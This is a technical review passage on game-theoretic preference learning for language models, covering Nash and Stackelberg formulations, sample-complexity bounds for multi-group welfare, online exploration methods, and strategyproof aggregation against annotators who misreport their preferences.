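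In separate runs, the full method scored 43.9%. Removing GPT-4o's answers cut this to 37.0%, about the same as offline DPO, but lowered the uncorrected win rate by less than one point. The drop to 37.0% therefore depends heavily on the length correction, which the researchers had not validated for such long answers. Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by nearly ten points compared with a matched run. Sampling one response per prompt instead of five made almost no difference.

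### Cycles or fresh data

Unlike offline training on a fixed dataset, these methods can represent cyclic preferences and collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs. The evidence suggests that collecting new comparisons explains most of the gains.

Cycles could hardly have mattered in the DNO study because GPT-4o gave each response a single score, and pairs built from one set of scores cannot form a cycle. The study acknowledges that it did not test intransitive preferences. It also did not evaluate the average of the policies, which is what the theory covers.

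Huang and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they ran SPPO with different preference models. For Gemma-2-9B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 38.4% before training, 48.8% after SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model, and 52.2% with their full method. About three quarters of the gain was thus achieved with a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent cycles. The full method changed both the preference model and the training schedule, so representing cycles may explain only part of the remaining quarter.

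That schedule multiplies the ranking part of the preference score by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the ranking part has a weight of 1.58. Using this schedule instead of equal weights raised the win rate from 43.0% to 44.75% in one test. The best result thus came from training that gave cycles less weight, although the schedule did not help in every test.

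Fresh data alone is not enough, either. In the DNO study, both SPPO and an online version of DPO performed worse than the original model. The researchers had barely tuned the two methods and draw no conclusions about them, but the result shows how much performance depends on implementation.

A direct test would be to train two policies, one with the full hybrid model and one with its cyclic part switched off, and ask people to judge both on prompts where repeated human comparisons have confirmed a cycle. If the policy trained with the full model had no advantage on those prompts, a developer could use the same on-policy training with an ordinary reward model.

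### Changing the game

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, called a Stackelberg game. A leader gives a response $y$, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x,y)}\, P(y \succ y' \mid x),$$

with KL penalties for both. The follower always knows what it has to beat, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. It picks the response whose worst defeat is mildest, so in the worked cycle the leader answers B and the follower answers A.

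The follower is useful if users can ask for another answer. If three equal groups have the rankings from Condorcet's example, two independent draws from the minimax winner include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The leader and follower reach 67% after two answers and 100% after three, because the follower moves round the cycle. But a lottery that never repeated an answer would do equally well.

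In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the leader tied with Nash-MD-PG. The follower's revisions beat Nash-MD-PG's answers 59.4% of the time and the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. This does not necessarily reflect cyclic preferences, since second drafts are often better. Each revised answer also requires generating two responses.

The method raised an eight-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, the DPO model scored 40.2%, ahead of the leader at 25.6% and the follower at 34.5%. The follower also became worse at obeying precise instructions. Pásztor and colleagues' convergence guarantee covers only the average policies, not the latest ones.

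*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* keeps the simultaneous game, but the players maximise a risk-sensitive objective instead of the average win rate. For example, one response might always beat half of the opponent's responses and always lose to the rest, while another wins half its comparisons against every response. Both have the same average win rate, but a risk-sensitive player prefers the second because its worst results are better. With a KL penalty, the game still has a unique equilibrium that one policy can find by playing against itself. Extragradient updates approach it at a geometric rate if the penalty is large enough relative to the sensitivity to risk.

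The paper presents this partly as a way to account for people who disagree, but its main version considers only variation across the opponent's responses. The preference model has already averaged over annotators, so a response that half of them love and half hate may seem to carry no risk. The paper also defines a version that measures risk across groups of annotators, which would account for such disagreement but needs a preference model for each group. The paper reports better safety results with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

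Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization has each policy compete against several opponents. If a policy's payoff is its average win rate against these opponents, this is equivalent to playing against a mixture of them. When all the players use the same policy, the equilibrium is then the same as in the two-player game, so any benefit would come from more stable training.

Markov-chain methods replace the game with a random process that starts with any response, repeatedly draws a random challenger, and switches to it with the probability that annotators prefer it. The policy plays each response in proportion to the time the process spends on it. In the worked cycle, A, B and C get 25%, 39% and 36%, and always answering B beats this policy about 55% of the time. If one response beats each of two evenly matched rivals 90% of the time, the minimax winner always plays it, but the Markov-chain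 policy plays it only 82% of the time. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the Markov-chain policy plays each response in proportion to $e^{r(y)}$, which is the RLHF policy with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that produces all responses equally often.

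## How much data the guarantees need

The convergence theorems for methods such as Nash-MD are stated in terms of training rounds and assume that the preference model's predictions are correct. A developer with a fixed set of comparisons also needs to know how much the amount of data limits the policy's quality. Zhong and colleagues prove results about this limit, both for groups with separate rewards and for preferences that may be cyclic.

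### Reading a finite-sample guarantee

The simplest guarantee bounds the error in estimating a single preference margin. If $n$ annotators drawn at random compare the same two responses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated margin is within $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ of the true one. For $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.27 with 100 annotators and 0.09 with 1,000.

Theorems about whole policies have the same ingredients, but the error they bound is usually the policy's suboptimality, which is the best achievable welfare minus the welfare of the learned policy. A 95% guarantee means that if developers repeated the whole data collection many times, no more than 5% of the datasets would lead to an error above the bound. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only doubles the number of annotators in the formula above, while halving the error quadruples it.

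Every such theorem also needs a coverage assumption. A million comparisons between A and B reveal nothing about C.

Bounds written with $\lesssim$ leave out a constant, so they show how the error changes as the data grow, but not how many comparisons are enough to reach a given error. Zhong and colleagues use such bounds in their theorems about group rewards, while their main theorem about cyclic preferences has explicit constants.

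### Pessimistic welfare optimisation

For group rewards, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit all the groups' rewards jointly, which gives estimated weights $\hat\theta_g$ for each group.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of all weights with $\|\theta - \hat\theta_g\|_{\Sigma_g} \le \Gamma$. The radius $\Gamma$ comes from the bound on the estimation error, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every group's true weights lie inside its set.
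3. For each policy, calculate the welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets.
4. Choose the policy whose worst-case welfare is highest.

Welfare rises with every group's value, so the least favourable combination simply gives each group its own lowest plausible value. Apart from a limit on the length of $\theta$, that value is

$$\hat V_g(\pi) - \Gamma\,\big\|\Sigma_g^{-1/2}\mu_\pi\big\|,$$

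where $\hat V_g(\pi)$ is the estimated value and $\mu_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The penalty is large if the policy relies on features that rarely differed between the responses the group compared.

Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.9 for each of two groups, but the estimate for the second group could be off by 0.6. Another policy has an estimated value of 0.7 for both groups, and each estimate could be off by 0.1. The two policies' worst-case scores under the egalitarian rule are 0.3 and 0.6, so the algorithm picks the second policy.

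Because of this caution, the group with the lowest plausible value may be the one with the poorest data rather than the one that is worst off. The egalitarian rule then steers the policy towards responses that this group is known to tolerate. Since $n$ is the smallest group's number of comparisons, one small group also widens every group's confidence set.

Theorem 3.4 bounds the resulting loss of Nash welfare. With $G$ groups, $n$ comparisons from each, $d$ features and rewards of rank $k$,

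$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C\,\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(k^2 + \frac{d k^2\log d}{G} + \log\frac G\delta\Big)}, \qquad C = \max_g \big\|\Sigma_g^{-1/2}\mu_{\pi^*}\big\|.$$

Here $J$ is the true welfare, $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The square-root term is the estimation error of the joint fit, and $C$ measures coverage.

The proof splits the loss into three parts, using $\hat J$ for the worst-case welfare:

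$$\big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. If the true rewards lie in the confidence sets, the last part is not positive either, because the worst-case value is then at most the true value. Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains. The data must therefore cover the responses that $\pi^*$ would give, but they can include very few of the responses that bad policies would give. Without pessimism, a poorly measured policy could be chosen because its value was overestimated by chance.

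Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons the bound requires. If the best policy depends on politeness, and the responses in each pair differ in politeness by only a tenth as much as they could, $C$ can be ten times larger, in which case the bound requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

The theorem compares $\hat\pi$ only with the best deterministic policy. In the earlier example where B is worth 0.4 to everyone, always answering B scores 0.1 less under the egalitarian rule than tossing a coin between A and C, and no amount of data would close that gap. The algorithm also has no KL penalty, though Zhong and colleagues say that the result extends to the case with a penalty, with an additional term proportional to the divergence between the learned policy and the best one.

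### One rate for three welfare rules

Theorem 3.8 gives the utilitarian and egalitarian rules the same bound because small errors in the groups' values cause only small errors in welfare. The utilitarian average changes by at most the average error, and the egalitarian minimum by at most the largest error. A geometric mean can change more, but if all values lie between $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, it changes by at most $v_{\max}/v_{\min}$ times the average error.

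The symbol $\lesssim$ omits that ratio. If values run from 0.1 to 1, the Nash bound is up to ten times larger than the utilitarian one, and the same guarantee takes up to a hundred times as many comparisons. Adding a large constant to every reward would bring the ratio close to 1 and reduce the data needed, but it would also weaken the rule's protection of badly served groups.

The shared bound is also stricter than the utilitarian rule needs. It uses the coverage of the worst-covered group for all three rules, although the proof for the utilitarian rule would work with the average coverage.

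### The lower bound and the remaining gap

Theorem 3.5 gives a statistical lower bound. For ranks above 6 and enough data, Zhong and colleagues construct problems on which any method has suboptimality of at least order $C\sqrt{k/n}$.

With more than $d \log d$ groups, or about 34,000 for a model with 4,096 features, the upper bound is of the order of $Ck/\sqrt n$. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt k$ in error, or $k$ in comparisons, so at rank 9 the algorithm might need nine times as much data as an ideal method. Zhong and colleagues connect this gap to an open problem in estimating shared features. With fewer groups, the error from learning the shared features dominates the upper bound, and the gap is wider.

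The construction behind the lower bound also gives every group the same preferences and the same $n$ comparisons, with the same answers. It proves that adding groups doesn't help if they add no new data. It does not rule out faster learning from independent datasets, which the upper bound covers. A limit of this order is still plausible for a group whose preferences nobody else shares, given Park and colleagues' similar lower bound for individual rewards.

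### Approximate Pareto efficiency

A policy with the highest Nash welfare is Pareto efficient, because any policy that gave one group more and no group less would have higher Nash welfare. The egalitarian rule doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency, since under it values of 4 and 4 tie with values of 4 and 9.

Theorem 3.7 extends the property to the learned policy. A policy is $\tau$-approximately efficient if no other deterministic policy can raise one group's value by a fraction $\tau$ without lowering another's. The bound on $\tau$ is the bound in Theorem 3.4 times the number of groups.

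That factor matters because Nash welfare is a $G$-th root, so a big gain for one group among many barely changes it. With 24 groups, a policy whose Nash welfare is within 1% of the best could still leave room for one group to gain up to 27%, since $1.01^{24} \approx 1.27$. The 27% applies to values that include the constant added to keep rewards positive, so it may be a large part of the range the group cares about.

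(The paper also proves an approximate form of the Pigou–Dalton principle, which concerns transfers that narrow the gap between two groups and keep their total fixed. It says that no such transfer can raise Nash welfare by much. This follows at once from near-optimality, because no change of any kind can.)

### A simulation with 24 groups

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with three prompts, nine responses, 24 groups, 24 features and rewards of rank 3. The groups form three clusters of eight, and groups in the same cluster have nearly identical tastes. Each cluster has a different favourite response. Of the other six responses, one is a compromise, four are neutral, and one is disliked by every group. Each comparison is between the disliked response and one of the other eight. Half the groups supply $n$ comparisons and half supply $2n$, with $n$ between 150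 and 3,000. The team repeated the test 100 times at each sample size.

They compared the algorithm with three baselines. One fits each group separately. The other two fit a single pooled reward, one weighting every comparison equally and the other weighting every group equally. Each method then chooses among all 729 deterministic policies.

The joint method had the lowest Nash suboptimality throughout, and its rewards were more accurate than those from separate fitting.

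| Comparisons from the smaller groups | Average error, joint fit | Average error, separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 |
| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 |

The theorem doesn't explain this advantage, because with these numbers the two leading terms under the square root are 9 and 28.6. They add up to about 38, more than the 24 for separate fitting.

An earlier step in the same proof gives a better prediction. It bounds the error averaged over groups, and the corresponding figure is about 12.5. The predicted advantage disappears when the proof then multiplies by the rank to cover every group individually. Counting parameters gives a better prediction still. The joint model has 135 free parameters and the separate models have 576, which suggests that the joint model's error is about 48% as large as that of the separate models. The observed figure at 3,000 comparisons is 53%.

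Both pooled baselines kept a gap that more data did not close. The reason can be worked out from the published rewards. With unlimited data, the pooled model ranks the compromise first on every prompt, because the compromise is the response that most reliably beats the ninth. The best deterministic policy under Nash welfare instead gives each cluster its favourite on one of the three prompts. Its welfare is about 9.22, slightly more than the 9.17 from always choosing the compromise. Both figures include a constant of 8.5 that was added to the rewards. This is the opposite of the error in the A, B, C example, where pooling hides a good compromise.

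The test suits the method, because the rewards have low rank, the algorithm is given that rank, and the comparisons cover every feature. The confidence radius contains a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The team checked several values against the true rewards and found that with the constant set to 2.4, all 24 confidence sets contained the truth in at least 98% of repeats at every sample size. A developer can't run that check on real annotators. Since no baseline combines joint fitting with ordinary, non-pessimistic estimates, the simulation doesn't show how much the pessimism contributes.

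### A pessimistic minimax winner

When preferences may be cyclic, Zhong and colleagues drop the rewards and estimate margins directly. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate every group's margin for every pair of responses, and average the groups with equal weight to get a table $\hat M$.
2. Subtract a penalty from each entry off the diagonal:
$$B(y,y') = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4GSN^2/\delta)}{\min_g n_g(y,y')}},$$
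where $S$ is the number of prompts, $N$ is the number of responses and $n_g(y,y')$ is how often group $g$ compared the pair.
3. Solve the game with payoffs $\hat M - B$ by linear programming, and play the resulting distribution.

Averaging within each group first stops a group with more data from dominating. For two equally weighted groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true minimax winner is also the response with the highest average reward. This is because $\sigma(a) + \sigma(b) \ge 1$ exactly when $a + b \ge 0$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' reward differences between a pair of responses. This can fail with three groups. If two groups' rewards are 2 higher for A than for B, and the third group's reward is 5 higher for B than for A, A gets 59% of the votes although B has the higher average reward.

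The penalty applies in both directions, so two closely matched responses each appear to lose to the other, and the algorithm hedges by mixing them. A policy can therefore randomise because there is little data, even if the preferences contain no cycle.

The paper's second simulation shows this, although it wasn't designed to. It has one prompt, three responses and two groups, and the second group supplies twice as many comparisons as the first. The first response beats the second by a margin of 0.021 and the third by 0.281, so it is a Condorcet winner and the preferences contain no cycle. Pooling the comparisons overweights the second group and makes the second response look best. The resulting loss is 0.021 however much data there is. The team reports that the pessimistic method's loss falls towards zero as data accumulate.

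The penalty falls slowly as the data grows. With 4,000 comparisons from the smaller group, the largest size, it is still about 0.10, five times the margin the algorithm has to detect. At the expected vote shares, the algorithm plays the first response about 60% of the time and the second about 40%, which loses about 0.008. Averaging the two groups equally with no penalty would lose about 0.002 on average, so the benefit over pooling comes from the equal weights. The team also found the penalty conservative in its own check, where half the penalty would still have covered the true margins in at least 99.4% of repeats.

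### A billion comparisons

Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no rival beats the learned policy by an average margin of more than

$$\varepsilon = 8N\log\!\Big(\frac{4GSN^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

The coverage constant $C$ now compares a pair's frequency when the true minimax winner meets any possible opponent to its frequency in the data. This is more demanding than coverage in the reward case because the data must include comparisons between the winner and every opponent, any of which might beat it.

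Suppose a problem is the size of the first simulation, with nine responses, three equally common prompts and 24 groups, and the goal is 95% confidence and a margin error of 0.1, which means losing no worse than 45 to 55. The logarithm is then about 13. By definition, $C$ is at least 12 here, and it equals 12 only if the winner plays all nine responses equally often.

| Basis for the calculation | Comparisons per group |
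|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 with the smallest possible coverage constant, 12 | 1.06 billion |
| Theorem 4.1 with a Condorcet winner and ideal sampling, 24 | 2.1 billion |
| Theorem 4.1 with a Condorcet winner and all pairs sampled equally, 108 | 9.5 billion |
| Direct estimate with all pairs sampled equally | 7,560 |

The last row comes from a simple argument. The minimax winner of an estimated table never loses in that table, so if every estimated margin is within 0.1 of the true one, the winner can't truly lose by more than 0.1. There are 108 combinations of prompt and pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 70 comparisons of each combination from every group are enough for this accuracy. The total is about 181,000 comparisons, which is large but feasible.

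The figure of a billion therefore comes from the proof rather than the problem itself. The penalty uses the least-sampled group and ignores that independent errors in 24 groups partly cancel. Another step introduces a factor of $N^2$, which is 81 here, even though the coverage constant already reflects the number of pairs.

The theorem is still useful for planning. It shows that the number of groups matters only logarithmically once coverage is fixed, and that balancing the pairs may help more than collecting extra comparisons of the same kind. It also covers uneven datasets, where the elementary argument fails. If one response beats all others, the theorem holds without any comparisons among the losers. A developer doesn't know the winner in advance, but can often guess the contenders and compare those with everything else.

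Neither calculation carries over to language models writing free text, because both treat each response to each prompt as a separate item.

### Responses that everyone dislikes

Theorem 4.3 limits how often the learned policy plays a response $b$ when no group prefers $b$ to some alternative $a$ and at least one group prefers $a$ to $b$.

The proof moves all of the policy's probability on $b$ to $a$. If each group is transitive, the new policy beats the old one by a margin of at least $p(b)^2 M(a,b)$. Theorem 4.1 says that nothing beats the old policy by more than $\varepsilon$, so

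$$p(b) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon / M(a,b)}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the groups together prefer $a$ by 75 to 25, the policy may play $b$ up to 14% of the time. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons because of the extra square root.

Transitivity here means that if a group prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other response. The result is false without this assumption. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, every group always prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. The minimax winner chooses each response a third of the time, even though for each one there is another that every group prefers. The theorem therefore allows cycles that come from pooling groups with transitive preferences, but not cycles within a group.

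### Collecting comparisons during training

Online methods choose what to compare as they learn, so they can fill gaps in coverage that offline methods cannot. In 2023, Wang, Liu and Jin analysed online learning with a single group, for both reward-based and general preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues has total regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. That method needs an explicit preference model and a subroutine that solves the whole game each time.

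Simpler methods such as INPO rely on sampling from the current policy for exploration. Nan and colleagues prove that this may not be enough by constructing a problem on which INPO stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium, with probability at least $1-\delta$, until it has drawn about $\tfrac{\delta}{4}e^{1/(4\beta)}$ samples, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 900 million samples. At $\beta = 0.1$ and the same $\delta$, it is less than one sample, so the bound is uninformative. Learning is slow when the reference model almost never produces an informative response, so the policy almost never tries it.

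Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last one. It also trains a second policy, the explorer, to find responses about which the existing data leave the most uncertainty. The regret bound again grows as $\sqrt T$, but without the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

The algorithm needs far more comparisons than rounds because, in each round, it re-estimates the win rate of every response collected so far. Over $T$ rounds, it uses roughly $T^4/4$ comparisons, or 26 million for 100 rounds. Halving the average error takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimise the batch size. Another version reduces total regret to the order of $\log T$, but needs a subroutine for solving games, as Ye and colleagues' method does.

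For language models, they replace the explorer's search with an approximation that takes less computation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Before this training, the model scored 34.8%. Each figure below is the mean of three runs.

| Step size | INPO | Practical version of ENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
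| 2 times | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 times | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 times | 30.2% | 58.3% |

INPO improved the model by 19 points at the default setting, with $\beta = 0.0025$, so this task did not resemble the worst case described by the exponential lower bound. The new method was no better at the default step size and outperformed INPO only at larger ones, where INPO became unstable (the two largest settings also used a weaker KL penalty). The stabilising term could explain this at least as well as better exploration could. The training feedback came from a reward model that scores one response at a time, so it contained no cyclic preferences.

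### Imperfect sources and uncertain margins

Another approach treats disagreement as error. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume one ideal set of preferences and $m$ sources, each of whose preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal by at most $\omega$ in total over $T$ rounds. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T/m} + \omega$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

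With 10,000 rounds and 25 annotators, the statistical part is 20. If each annotator is off by one percentage point per round, $\omega$ is 100, and recruiting more annotators hardly helps. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with regret of the order of $\omega\sqrt T$ in bad cases. Here that equals 10,000, which means no reliable learning. For groups with lasting differences, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the average error never disappears. Treating these differences as error is reasonable if one group is right and the others are mistaken, but not if the groups have legitimate preferences that conflict.

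Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead look for the policy with the best win rate against the strongest rival under the least favourable plausible preferences. Preferences count as plausible if their KL divergence from the estimated preferences, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$. This shared budget is less pessimistic than the penalty of Zhong and colleagues, which allows the worst case for every pair at once. If the true preferences fall within the budget, the worst-case value is a certified lower bound on performance.

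The shared budget also makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier substitute. They prove that the average of their algorithm's iterates approaches a solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of optimisation steps, not comparisons. In their experiments, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than Nash-MD on every small tabular problem, and language-model judges preferred it in five of six summarisation settings.

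The guarantee depends on the amount of data through $\rho$. The substitute never overstates the worst-case value but may understate it, and unless a further condition holds, the guaranteed limit on this shortfall is at least $\rho/(4\beta)$. For three responses with 100 comparisons per pair, a 95% confidence region corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.04$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the shortfall could be as much as ten percentage points of win rate. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, it could be as much as about one point.

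## When annotators misreport to sway the outcome

The guarantees for several groups assume that annotators answer honestly, or at least that their errors are small. Zhong and colleagues state that their analysis assumes non-strategic feedback. But an annotator who cares how the model behaves may get a policy they prefer by giving false answers.

### Why exaggeration can pay

Suppose three annotators value extra detail in an answer at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5. If the third annotator reports 3 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 1.2, while the median stays at 0.4.

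The higher mean changes the policy if detail has a downside. Suppose the extra length lowers each annotator's utility by 0.8. A developer who uses the true mean leaves the detail out, but one who uses the exaggerated mean includes it. The third annotator then gains 0.1, and the other two lose 0.6 and 0.4.

Annotators can exaggerate their preferences even when they submit only comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who gives detail a weight of 0.9 picks the more detailed of two otherwise equal answers 71% of the time, and one who gives it a weight of 3 does so 95% of the time. An annotator can therefore imitate a strong preference for detail by choosing the more detailed answer even when unsure.

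The median resists this exaggeration, but it can also give a worse result when annotators are honest. If the third annotator really did value detail at 3, including it would be better on average, but the median would still leave it out. The labels are the same in both cases, so a rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores sincere strong preferences.

### What strategyproofness requires

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write $J_i(\pi)$ for annotator $i$'s true expected reward under policy $\pi$, and require

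$$\mathbb{E}\,J_i\big(\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,J_i\big(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big).$$

Here $D_i$ holds the annotator's honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ holds labels that follow some false reward function, and $D_{-i}$ holds everyone else's labels. A method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if an annotator can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by lying.

The definition covers one dishonest annotator at a time, who picks a false reward function in advance and labels every pair according to it. It doesn't cover annotators who flip selected labels or coordinate with one another.

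### How one annotator can manipulate existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that pessimistic welfare maximisation is not strategyproof. In their example, response A scores ½ on each of two features, and response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator values only the first feature and the other only the second, so the utilitarian rule picks A, whose total welfare is 1 compared with ¾ for B.

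Now suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Their reported reward for A falls to 0, the reported totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B, and the rule picks B. The first annotator's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the other annotator's falls to 0. The same lie works under Nash welfare with the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to keep rewards positive. Pessimism gives no protection because the example assumes unlimited data, so there is no uncertainty to penalize.

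The egalitarian rule fails in a similar way. If the second annotator values both features at ½, the rule again chooses A under honest reports, which gives both annotators ½. The same lie makes A look bad for the first annotator, so the rule switches to B. If the policy can randomise, it answers B only 4/7 of the time, but the liar still gains.

A single annotator who misreports can greatly reduce the total value of the chosen response. Suppose nine of ten annotators each put a weight of 1/9 on accuracy. Response A scores almost 1 on accuracy, so it is worth almost 1 in total. Response B is worth 0.01 to the tenth annotator and nothing to the rest, but it scores almost 1 on a feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points. By claiming to put a weight of 1 on bullet points, the tenth annotator can get the developer to choose B, which lowers the true total by about 99%. This only works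 because the other nine have weak preferences. If each of them put a weight of 1 on accuracy and weights were capped at 1, one liar could not outvote them.

### What every strategyproof rule gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on every strategyproof method. If each of $m$ annotators gives their favourite response a reward of 1, every such method falls short of the best average reward by $(m-1)/m$ in the worst case. With ten annotators, it may achieve only a tenth of the best average, however much data there is.

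The proof gives every response its own feature, so that annotators can hold any ranking of the responses and the training method becomes a voting rule. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a deterministic voting rule that can select at least three different options is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. A dictatorship does badly when all the other annotators dislike the dictator's favourite response.

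For randomised policies, the proof uses a different example. Ten annotators each have a favourite that is worth almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99. Always giving the shared choice yields an average of 0.99, while giving a random annotator's favourite yields about 0.1. The proof assumes that a strategyproof rule can only mix dictatorships with rules confined to two fixed responses, which leaves out some strategyproof rules. For example, a developer could pick a random annotator and toss a coin between that person's top two responses. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and it averages about 0.55 in the example. The rule would do badly if the shared choice were further down everyone's list, so the theorem is probably right, but the published argument is incomplete.

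### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently, meaning that the average feature vectors of the available policies fill a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and its minimum if its weight is negative. Choosing a policy therefore reduces to one yes-or-no question per feature, and majority voting on each question gives annotators no reason to lie.

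Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each annotator's estimated weights.
3. Take one set of weights from each confidence set and compute the median for each feature separately. Collect all the medians that can arise this way.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

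If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. An annotator who agrees with the sign of the median already gets the outcome they prefer. One who disagrees can only leave the median unchanged by misreporting, or move it further in the direction they oppose.

The argument fails if including one feature means leaving out another. Suppose a short answer has room for an example or a source, but not both, and three annotators value them as follows.

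| | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The developer includes the source. If annotator 1 claims not to value sources at all, the median for sources drops to 0.3 and the developer includes the example instead. Annotator 1 gains 0.1, while the others lose 0.1 and 0.5. Features of text often compete like this, so the box assumption is unlikely to hold for language models.

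### The truthfulness and welfare bounds

With estimated rewards, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains no more from lying than

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(m/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \big\|\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\mu_\pi\big\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. The coverage constant $\kappa_i$ considers every policy, not just the best one, because a lie might lead to any of them. The unstated constant includes a factor of $2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This is about 22 for $R=3$ and 22,000 for $R=10$.

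The remaining incentive to misreport is mostly harmless. An annotator with a weak preference may exaggerate it so that estimation noise does not hide its direction, but a weakly dominant strategy (one at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do) never reverses that direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their welfare bound still holds if annotators follow any such strategy.

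That welfare bound, Theorem 4.2, says that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(m/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; m\,C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures how well each annotator's data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as annotators are added. The second is estimation error, and it grows with the number of annotators. If we ignore constants, logarithms and coverage, the two terms are equal when $n=m^3$, which for 40 annotators means 64,000 comparisons each. With 1,000 comparisons each, the bound is smallest for about six annotators.

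The first term has a more serious problem because it relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as annotators are added. This is true if opinions on each feature are spread symmetrically, but not in general. In the earlier 60–40 example, the median favours A however many people the developer asks, although B has the higher average reward. The method therefore converges to the majority's choice on each feature, which is the best policy on average only if the median and the mean favour the same option.

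When all the annotators agree, the first term disappears, but the factor of $m$ in the second remains. Pooling all their comparisons would give a bound $m^{1.5}$ times smaller, or about 250 times smaller for 40 annotators. Part of this gap comes from a loose proof, since with one feature the median cannot move further than the largest individual error. But part of it is a real loss of precision, because with one feature the range of possible medians is about as wide as one annotator's confidence interval. Forty annotators who agree therefore give little more precision than one, and matching the pooled estimate would take about 40 times as much data.

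The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method performs on real preferences.

### Voting on each choice

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the box assumption by treating each choice between two responses as a separate vote. The developer works out which response each annotator's reward favours, and the more votes a response gets, the more likely the policy is to choose it. Only the direction of each preference counts, so exaggeration has no effect. The proof assumes linear rewards and leaves out the estimation errors that Kleine Buening and colleagues account for.

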